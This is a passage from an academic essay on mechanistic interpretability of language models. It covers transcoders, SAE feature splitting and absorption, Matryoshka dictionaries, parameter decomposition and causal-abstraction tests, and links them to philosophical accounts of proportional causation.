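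Something similar may happen in real models. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that this makes the graph easier to read but can hide how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. In the Dallas graph, the direct path to "Austin" is therefore more suspect than the path through Texas. A transcoder biased towards shallow circuits could exaggerate the direct path, but that bias would not explain an extra step.

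Researchers also dispute whether transcoders are worth the effort of training. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure. Arora and colleagues reply that Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were. A fairer test would have traced neurons with the same gradient method and changed nothing else.

### Finding a variable inside a vector

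*MIB* also tests whether researchers can locate a known variable, such as the country a city belongs to, in the residual stream. They choose part of the activation vector, copy its value from a counterfactual prompt, and check whether the answer changes as an algorithm with that variable predicts. The score is the percentage of correct predictions.

Some of these tests measure something close to proportionality. Suppose a prompt asks which continent Paris is on, and the researchers swap only the part that is supposed to encode the country. The answer should stay the same, but it should change if the prompt asks for the country. The tests include equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, so swapping too much loses points on the first kind and swapping too little loses points on the second.

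The benchmark compares five choices of what to swap. A trained mask selects which coordinates, principal components or SAE features to include. Distributed alignment search learns the directions from the variable itself. The averages below cover the 16 combinations of model and variable for which *MIB* reports results for all five choices. The two examples are the country of a city in Llama 3.1 8B and the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question in Gemma 2 2B. All figures are averages across layers.

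| What the researchers swapped | Average | Country | Position of right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 71.5% | 58% | 77% |
| Selected coordinates | 64.4% | 53% | 63% |
| Selected SAE features | 57.5% | 50% | 51% |
| Selected principal components | 57.3% | 48% | 52% |
| Whole vector | 50.1% | 47% | 44% |

Averaged across layers, SAE features did worse than plain coordinates in all 16 cases, while the trained directions did better than the coordinates in 15. The exception was a variable for carrying the one in addition, which no method located well in Gemma. If we compare each method's best layer instead, SAE features beat the coordinates in three cases, by one point each.

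*MIB* therefore supports the claim that SAE features are no better than "neurons" for this purpose, but it uses "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector. The coordinates in this test come from the residual stream, whereas Arora and colleagues studied MLP activations. A mask can also select many coordinates at once, so the result doesn't mean that single coordinates are good explanations. It does suggest that an SAE often divides the vector into features that don't match the variable we care about.

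The trained directions unsurprisingly did best, since they were the only features built using the variable. This is an advantage when we already know which variable to look for. SAEs and transcoders can suggest variables we hadn't thought of, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

More flexible methods score even higher. In the 2025 competition, adding a simple nonlinear function raised the average score for the country variable in Llama from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't use, so a higher score isn't always better evidence.

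On this evidence, the choice of nodes should depend on the effect we want to explain. Heads and their connections are better for explaining how information moves between tokens. We usually need features or directions to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another, because a whole head or layer combines too many functions. Trained directions are the best supported option when we know the variable in advance. Anyone who uses dictionary features should report how much of the effect passes through error nodes and confirm the main steps by intervening on the original model.

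### Splitting up the weights

Attention heads are exact parts of a model but mix several functions. Learned features are more specific, though they only approximate the model. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid both problems by dividing the model's weights into simple parts.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this method trains components to add up to the original weights, while only the few with the highest attributions are active on each input. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, divides the weights into rank-one pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. It also learns to estimate which pieces matter for each input, instead of always choosing a fixed number.

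A small matrix shows the idea. We can write the weight matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) as the sum of two rank-one pieces:

- piece 1, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2);
- piece 2, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

For the input (1, 1), the full matrix gives (4, 4), and so does piece 1 alone, because piece 2 gives zero. For (1, −1), the full matrix gives (2, −2), which comes entirely from piece 2. If only these two inputs occur, just one piece contributes to each output, even though changing any of the four original weights would change both outputs.

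Even if the supposedly unused pieces contribute nothing in one test, their effects might be cancelling out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this in a language model with adversarial parameter decomposition. During training, an adversary looks for combinations of these pieces whose removal would do the most damage, and the decomposition has to preserve the model's behaviour even when they are removed. This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance, which requires that further changes to the details not alter the effect once the relevant variables are fixed. Training against an adversary tests this condition much more severely than averaging over random ablations, although it still considers only ablations, not every possible change.

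A matrix usually has many decompositions. We could also have split the example by columns, into one piece with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). Both pieces are active for both inputs, so the requirement to use few pieces favours the first split. That requirement may not always select a single decomposition in a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, therefore tie each piece to the activation features that it reads or writes. They applied the method to Qwen-3-8B and used it to recover mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit. Tying pieces to features makes the decomposition easier to interpret, but it again relies on learned features, so missing features may leave gaps in the account of the weights.

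Parameter decomposition may combine the exactness of heads with the specificity of features. A good test would be to ablate the pieces that matter for one task and measure the damage to performance on other tasks, as Li and Subramani did. A decomposition can meet its training objective without separating the weights used for different tasks.

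## How finely to divide features

Anyone who explains a model by its dictionary features has to decide how large the dictionary should be. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer and compared their features for base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and the symbols + and /. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, though it seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more. This replacement of one feature by several narrower ones is called feature splitting.

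We could explain why the model continues a string as base64 by citing the one broad feature or whichever narrow feature was active. This choice is like the one between citing red and citing scarlet only if the narrow features are related to the broad one as shades are to a colour.

### Are split features like shades of red?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* lists the features that philosophers usually attribute to this relation. Three of them matter most here:

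- *Exclusion.* Determinates of one determinable, at the same level of detail, exclude each other. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over.
- *Entailment.* Anything that has a determinate also has the determinable.
- *Shared dimensions.* Determinates differ along the determinable's own dimensions. Shades of red differ in hue, saturation and brightness, which are the dimensions of colour.

We can apply each condition either to the properties of the text or to the features inside the model, and the answers can differ.

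A token that consists of one digit contains no letters, so these two properties of the text exclude each other. The properties behind the first and third features are compatible, since "ICAgICAg" consists of letters and also encodes text. Inside the model, even the letter and digit features don't exclude each other, because a researcher can switch on both at once. This alone isn't decisive, since exclusion has exceptions among ordinary determinables too, such as a sauce that is both sweet and sour.

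Entailment does better, because every digit in a base64 string is part of a base64 string. The features seem to match this, since the three narrow ones together cover the tokens on which the broad one fired. But the broad and narrow features here come from different dictionaries, and entailment often fails between a broad and a narrow feature in the same dictionary.

Whether the third condition is met depends on the split. Base64 strings differ in their characters and in what they encode, so both could count as dimensions of base64. Other splits look more like conjunctions. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as texts on machine learning. Subject matter isn't a dimension of the word "the", so "'the' in a text on machine learning" is related to "the" as "red triangle" is to "red". It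 is related to "text on machine learning" in the same way. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) holds that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable (presumably apart from those in a single series, since scarlet is a determinate of both red and coloured). But Bricken and colleagues found that features both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so their refinements don't form a tree.

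*Crimson brain, red mind* uses these conditions to argue against Yablo's claim that brain states are determinates of mental states. *Determination and mental causation* (Worley 1997) makes a similar argument from a stricter account of determination. But proportionality doesn't require the full determination relation. Yablo's later definition covers conjunctions, and Woodward's conditional irrelevance requires only that each fine state fix one coarse state. Entailment is therefore the one condition of the three that proportionality requires.

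### Features with holes

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that entailment fails in practice. They used public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B to study how the model identifies the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a simple classifier can detect the S from the model's activations.

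Another feature, number 1085, fires on "short" instead. Its cosine similarity with the classifier's S direction is only about a fifth of 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. When the researchers set 1085 to zero, the model's preference for "S" as the first letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. They call this *feature absorption*, because the narrow feature does part of what the broad one would otherwise do.

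Being the word "short" entails starting with S, but the features don't preserve this entailment, since feature 1085 ("short") fires without feature 6510 ("starts with S"). The explanation that the model answered "S" because its "starts with S" feature was active is therefore correct for most words but not for "short".

Training produces such holes because it penalizes activations. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct the vector with a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would contain that direction twice.

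Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the autoencoder learned one feature for the first without the second and another for the two combined. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, states that the incentive exists whenever one concept implies another.

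Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because their measure counts a case only if none of the main features for a letter activate and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

"A is for Absorption" treats some splits as harmless. In a dictionary for layer 0, one feature responds to words that start with a lower-case "l" and another to words that start with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both features identifies L-words much better than one that uses either alone, so a researcher can find the pair and treat it as one variable. Absorption is harder to repair because the words that a first-letter feature misses are scattered over other features, whose labels, such as "short", don't show that they also carry first-letter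 information.

### No dictionary size is canonical

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, we could settle the question of grain by training larger and larger dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they are not made of smaller units.

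To test completeness, they used a method called SAE stitching. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. They call a feature *novel* if adding it lowers the error, which means it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it raises the error, they call it a *reconstruction* feature, because the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the combined version counts it twice. A reconstruction feature can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

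They couldn't test every combination, so they sorted features by their cosine similarity to the closest feature in the smaller dictionary. Adding a feature with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error. In two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4.

The second-smallest dictionary had 1,536 features, and 657 of them had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. Adding those 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information entirely and describe other information coarsely.

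Swapping reconstruction features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one usually reduced the number of features active at once. Some of these features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two active at a time, or with nine features such as "blue square", one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine if the dictionary has room for them.

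Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic using *meta-SAEs*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the feature directions of another dictionary instead of on a model's activations. They trained one to rebuild each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 features from an average of four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

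Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features. They recommend that researchers try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they don't offer a rule for choosing the size.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, because adding features reduced the error. The evidence about atomicity is weaker, because the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the meta-SAE works on those directions without running GPT-2. The Einstein direction may be roughly a sum of other directions even if later layers always respond to it as a whole. To find out whether later layers use the parts separately, we would have to change one part, such as "Germany", and see which outputs change.

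### Keeping broad and narrow features together

If large dictionaries lose broad features and small ones miss narrow features, an obvious solution is to train both at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with nested dictionaries, which they named after Russian dolls. In their largest experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss is the sum of the errors at every size:

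loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + an auxiliary term,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. A hole in an early feature now has a cost. If "starts with S" were silent on "short" because a much later feature covered that word, the smallest dictionary would fail to reconstruct the S.

A small model trained on children's stories shows the benefit of Matryoshka dictionaries. An ordinary dictionary with 300 features has one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features has separate features for Lily and Sue, and also a feature for female names that still fires on both.

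On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka dictionaries with standard ones that also had 40 features active per token on average:

| | Matryoshka | Standard (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training also took about 50% longer, but the method nearly restored entailment within one dictionary, at least for first letters, so broad and narrow features are both available for comparison. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

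We can't tell from a Matryoshka dictionary which of its levels to cite. The researchers chose the five sizes, and the early features are broad because broad features reconstruct the most when few are available. That "female name" remains a feature shows it is useful for describing the activations, but not that later layers treat all female names alike.

### Why dictionaries split hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that standard dictionary learning has to split hierarchies whatever the network does. The theory concerns ideal solutions to the usual problem, which is to choose feature directions W of length 1, activations z that are never negative, and a constant b so as to minimise the average of

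‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ Σ z.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on activations, with λ as its weight. Dorrell derives a condition that every optimum has to meet. For two features whose directions are at an angle θ, and which are each sometimes off, it implies that −cos θ must lie within the range of

(z₂ − m₂) / m₂

over the inputs where the first feature is off. Here m₂ is the average activation of the second feature. The same must hold with the features exchanged.

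Suppose first that the features are independent and that the second has strength 1 on a tenth of inputs. Then m₂ is 0.1, and the expression is −1 when the second feature is absent and 9 when it is present. Both cases occur while the first feature is off, so the range runs from −1 to 9. This range includes every possible value of −cos θ, so the two features are stable at any angle.

If the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate directions for "dog" and "labrador".

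Replacing "dog" with "other dog" solves the problem. When either "other dog" or "labrador" is off, the other feature may be on or off, so both ranges widen again. Feature splitting does this by dividing "dog" into breeds. Absorption does it by narrowing "dog" to "dog of a breed that has no feature of its own". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting.

Splitting also has no natural end. If two features are active on an input, one feature aligned with that input can replace them at a lower penalty, by the same arithmetic as with "short". If the dictionary is large enough, an optimal one can have a separate feature for every data point, except that points on the same ray from b can share one and points within λ of b need none. This result seriously weakens the conjecture about true features, because an unlimited dictionary can come close to listing its training data rather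 than the network's concepts.

Dorrell checked the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used to train it, none of about 14 million feature pairs violated the condition. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most were hierarchical. On French text, a feature that normally marks French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and it ignores the encoder that real SAEs use to compute their activations. Dorrell tested only pairs and samples of up to 100 features. The theory also doesn't directly cover Matryoshka dictionaries, which have a different loss. Bussmann and colleagues' success with them is consistent with the diagnosis, since they also attribute splitting and absorption to the training objective.

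We should therefore infer very little about a network's own grain from feature splitting. A large enough dictionary will split base64 whether the network uses a single variable for it or separate variables for letters and digits, so the split is not evidence for either. Likewise, a hole in "starts with S" is no reason to think that the network handles "short" as an exception.

Splitting shows that the activations differ in some way between letters and digits, or the encoder couldn't tell them apart. It doesn't show whether the difference matters to the output, because dictionary training uses only the activations. If two narrow features differ in their effects, that is good evidence of a real distinction, since the training did nothing to create the difference. Bricken and colleagues found such a difference among the three base64 features. All three promote largely the same tokens, but the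 digit feature promotes digits much less than the other two do. They attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit that is its own token is followed by something else.

### Choosing the grain by the effect

A procedure for choosing between a broad feature and its parts follows from this:

1. Choose the effect and the range of prompts.
2. Switch the broad feature on and off, and measure the effect.
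3. With the broad feature off, switch on each narrow feature in turn at its typical strength, on the same prompts.
4. Merge the narrow features whose effects agree to within a tolerance chosen in advance, and keep the others apart.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose we take a set of prompts, switch off every base64 feature, and then switch on one at a time.

| Feature switched on | Text continues as base64 | Next character is a digit |
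|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Broad base64 feature | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Letters | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Encoded text | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The broad feature is the better cause to cite when explaining why the text continues as base64. It raises the probability of that continuation from 0.02 to 0.96, while replacing one narrow feature with another changes the probability by at most 0.02.

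If "none" and the three narrow features are equally likely, the full list carries 0.632 bits of information about whether the text continues as base64. Merging the three narrow features loses only 0.001 bits.

The three narrow base64 features explain better than the broad one why the next character is a digit. The broad feature gives a probability of 0.11, which is wrong for all three narrow features. The full list carries 0.044 bits about this effect, and merging the three loses 0.038, or about 85%. The features for letters and encoded text have the same effect, though, so we can merge those two and distinguish only digits from the rest.

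*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes an idealised model of splitting in which the narrow features all have the same direction as the broad feature, but each responds to a different part of its inputs. Replacing one narrow feature with another at the same strength then leaves the activation vector unchanged, so it can't change anything later in the network. In this model, therefore, no effect could justify the split. Real narrow features often have slightly different directions, and the procedure tests whether those differences matter.

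The choice of intervention affects the result. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that if several features carry the same information, ablating one leaves the others in place, so the group looks less important than it is. To test the broad variable in a large dictionary, we should ablate all its parts together. Switching a feature on avoids this problem but can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Results from both kinds of intervention are therefore more convincing than results from either alone.

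A feature's effect can also vary with the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) recommends repeating an intervention in different contexts, because a feature may support one operation, such as copying, while the context supplies what to copy. Two such features could favour different words on every prompt and still do the same thing. We would wrongly treat them as distinct if we compared them on different prompts, or if we described their effect as favouring a particular word when we wanted to explain the copying.

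Chanin and colleagues carried out something close to this procedure on "short". After finding that feature 1085 had a large effect on the first letter, they removed the S direction from it and ablated what was left, which had no significant effect. Everything else that the feature represents about the word is therefore irrelevant to the answer "S", at least in this example. The answer depends on how much of the S direction is present at the token, whichever feature supplies it. Feature 6510 is too narrow to be that variable because it misses "short", and feature 1085 includes too much. The researchers found the right variable by training a classifier on the letter, so the best grain for an effect may not correspond to any single entry in the dictionary.

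## Algorithm variables and the test of causal abstraction

Researchers can start with a whole algorithm instead of a single variable such as a word's first letter. They write down steps that a network might carry out, then look for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables under intervention. If the match is exact, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory.

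### Matching a network to an algorithm

A claim of causal abstraction has four parts:

1. The low-level model is the network. Its variables are activations, and its weights determine how each activation depends on earlier ones.
2. The high-level model is the algorithm, which usually has far fewer variables.
3. An alignment map gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations, along with a function that converts their values into a value of the variable. It can leave some activations out.
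4. Interventions have to match. Suppose i is an intervention on the network that the map can translate. If we carry out i, run the network and translate the result, we must get the same as if we translate i and run the algorithm:

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment map combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. They connect merging values to proportionality and illustrate it with Yablo's pigeon, since "red" merges many shades.

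A 2022 blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a simple example. A network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we suspect that it first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. For the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm has S = 4 and outputs 9. For 4, 5, 6, it has S = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace S with 9, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14.

To see how a network could pass the same test, suppose its hidden layer has two neurons,

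h₁ = x + y + 2z and h₂ = 2x + 2y − z,

and its output is 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂, which equals x + y + z. Both neurons mix S with z, but we can recover S as (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 and z as (2h₁ − h₂)/5.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | S | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 3, 5 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Input 4, 5, 6 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| First run with S from the second | 19 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| First run with h₁ from the second | 21 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
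| First run with h₂ from the second | 14 | 12 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 |

When we copy only S, the network outputs 14, as the algorithm predicts. If we copy a whole neuron, we change S and z together and get the wrong answer, so neither neuron plays the role of S.

Copying S in this way is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. During a run on a *base* input, it sets one variable to the value that variable would have on a *source* input, so the new value always comes from a real input.

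A different algorithm would add y and z first, then add x. If we copied y + z from the second run, this algorithm would output 1 + 11 = 12. We can prove that it doesn't fit the hidden layer. The inputs 1, 3, 5 and 3, 1, 5 put both neurons in the same state, although y + z is 8 for the first and 6 for the second. Copying anything from the layer therefore has the same effect whichever of these inputs is the source, but copying y + z in the algorithm would give outputs that differ by 2.

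### Scoring a match and searching for one

Real networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1/n) Σ 𝟙[N(b, s) = A(b, s)].

The sum runs over n pairs of a base b and a source s. N(b, s) is the network's output on the base after we copy the variable's activations from the source, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. 𝟙[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Zahedi and colleagues reported a score of this kind, 92%, for the state variable in Gemma.

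If every input serves as its own source, swaps change nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. Using different sources makes the test harder, and as the Stanford AI Lab points out, a network can get every answer right and still have an imperfect IIA.

In the example, we found the direction for S by hand. Distributed alignment search, which did best in the *MIB* comparison, learns such directions:

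1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with k perpendicular directions of length 1, written as the rows of a matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, giving activations h_b and h_s, and replace h_b with h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b). This copies the source's position along the k directions and leaves everything else alone.
4. Finish the run and adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.
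5. Measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

For S, the matrix has a single row, (1, 2)/√5. The two runs differ by (7, 9), and the part of this difference along the row is (5, 10). Adding it to (14, 3) gives (19, 13), as in the table.

Trained networks often need this kind of rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that learned to take two pairs of objects and report whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't align the algorithm's variables with groups of neurons until they rotated the hidden layer.

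### Does a perfect score mean proportionality?

Suppose the equation holds for every intervention, and consider two hidden states that differ in detail but both translate to S = 9 and z = 5. Both correspond to the same intervention on the algorithm, and that intervention produces only one output, so the network must give that output in both states. Once we fix S and z, the remaining detail makes no difference to the output. This is Woodward's conditional irrelevance, and also what Yablo means when he calls a cause "enough".

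A high IIA in an experiment supports only a weaker claim. Interchange interventions test only states that some combination of real inputs produces, and the average can be high even when the detail matters for a group of inputs.

Even if the match is perfect, S might not be *required*. For example, we can add a third neuron, h₃ = x − y, which the output ignores. The hidden layer now distinguishes 1 + 3 from 2 + 2, and the following models all have an IIA of 1.

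| High-level model | What it distinguishes in the hidden layer | IIA | Proportionality to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | x, y and z | 1 | 0.60 |
| S = x + y, output = S + z | S and z | 1 | 0.72 |
| A table of inputs and outputs | at most the total | 1 | 1 |

The network is an abstraction of itself under the identity map. A lookup table has no intermediate variables, so we can intervene only on its inputs, and it passes the test if its outputs are correct. We can also write the lookup table as an algorithm that computes one intermediate variable, the total, and outputs it. The last column uses Gebharter and Eronen's measure and assumes that each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

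IIA therefore doesn't determine which of these three grains to use. The proportionality measure does, but it selects the total, which gives no information about how the network reached its answer. The rule that selects the coarsest grouping has the same problem.

Preferring the coarsest model works better if we first require certain variables to stay separate. By Woodward's test, S and z should be separate because we can change either without the other. Among models that keep z separate, the one with S is the coarsest that fits. It merges 1 + 3 with 2 + 2, which have the same effect for every z. We can't make it coarser by merging S = 4 with S = 5, because they never have the same effect.

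We also have to state what we want to explain. If we only want to explain whether the output is even, only the parity of S and z matters. The algorithm with the exact value of S still scores 1, but it contains needless detail. A researcher can check for such detail by merging some of a variable's values and measuring IIA again. If the score doesn't fall, distinguishing between the merged values was unnecessary for the explanation.

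### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested a real model on the same kind of sum. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then looked in each layer for seven possible variables: x, y, z, x + y, y + z, x + z and the total.

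Up to layer 4, distributed alignment search could find x, y and z separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. Between those layers, every variable except the total fitted some swaps but not others. Of the three partial sums, x + y did best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it reaches y after x but before z.

The total had a perfect score in every layer, including the early ones where the model hadn't yet added anything. Pîslar and colleagues call the algorithm with this variable trivial. Its score shows that the 256 dimensions they searched are enough to carry everything the output depends on, but it doesn't show that the model has computed a sum there.

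They ask what to make of an IIA of, say, 70%, which could mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is thoroughly misleading. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had dealt with partial success by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap between them worked. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. They let different algorithms cover different inputs instead. Their method works as follows:

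1. Test each algorithm on swaps between every pair of inputs.
2. Set a minimum IIA.
3. For each algorithm, collect as many inputs as possible without letting its IIA on them fall below the minimum, starting with the inputs on which it does best.
4. Assign the largest of these sets to its algorithm, then repeat with the remaining inputs.
5. Assign any inputs left over to the trivial algorithm.

Coverage is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. A table has zero coverage, so it is ruled out as a complete explanation. But coverage doesn't measure grain, because an input counts the same whether its algorithm uses x or x + y.

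In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with two variables, three optional negations and either "and" or "or", which makes 64 possible inputs. No single intermediate variable covered more than half of these with perfect accuracy. One combination of two variables covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the minimum IIA to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 80% was no evidence for one algorithm over another.

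The combined models fit better, but they need an extra variable to record which algorithm applies to each input. Pîslar and colleagues set its values by checking where each algorithm succeeds. Unless we can describe the resulting groups of inputs, this variable is a list of cases, and we could always improve the fit by making the list longer. A combined model is a better explanation if the groups follow a rule, such as one algorithm for small numbers and another for large ones.

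### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

The third neuron we added to the small network also lets the rival algorithm fit. The hidden layer now retains x, y and z separately, so we can describe its state by x, z and R, where R = y + z. If we copy R from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, R becomes 11, while x stays at 1 and z at 5. The matching activations are 17, 9 and −5, and the output is 12, as the rival predicts. The same method works for every pair of inputs, so the rival now has an IIA of 1 too.

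The network still computes its output in the same way, since the output doesn't depend on the new neuron. The rival fits because we hold x and z fixed when we change R, so only y can change, here from 3 to 6. We are therefore setting y, although we appear to be setting a stored sum of y and z.

No rotation can produce this alignment, so distributed alignment search wouldn't give the rival a perfect score. This result depends partly on how the third neuron happens to be scaled. If it carried √5(x − y) instead of x − y, a rotation would also work.

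Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If we allow any reversible map within each layer, including non-linear ones, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer retains enough information to identify the input;
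- every layer has states that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The first two conditions let the map compute from a layer's state the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have. The third lets it handle a swap by producing a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The two-neuron network doesn't meet the second condition, which is why we could rule out the rival there.

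The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that they can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained some, using reversible neural networks in place of rotations. They first repeated the task of comparing two pairs of objects, with a small network that was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with non-linear maps it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps achieved an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

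They then used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on models of every size when the weights were random. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the smaller trained models that hadn't learned the task, though less accurately.

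A model with random weights can't be carrying out this algorithm. Its activations probably still contain the names and their order, which lets the map compute the right answer and set activations that produce it. A high IIA with a flexible map may therefore be due more to the map than to the network. This supports Arad and colleagues' warning about very flexible methods.

In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a sufficiently complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too can supply part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust rotations more, but admit that they can't formally justify this. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network represents non-linearly, but without any restriction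 we can find variables that it doesn't use.

### Is this Franklin-Hall's objection again?

Franklin-Hall objected that bad explanations can meet Woodward's condition if we can choose variables freely. Sutter and colleagues show that causal abstraction has a similar problem, since we can make almost any algorithm fit a network if nothing restricts the maps we use. Both conditions exclude too little because nothing limits what counts as a variable.

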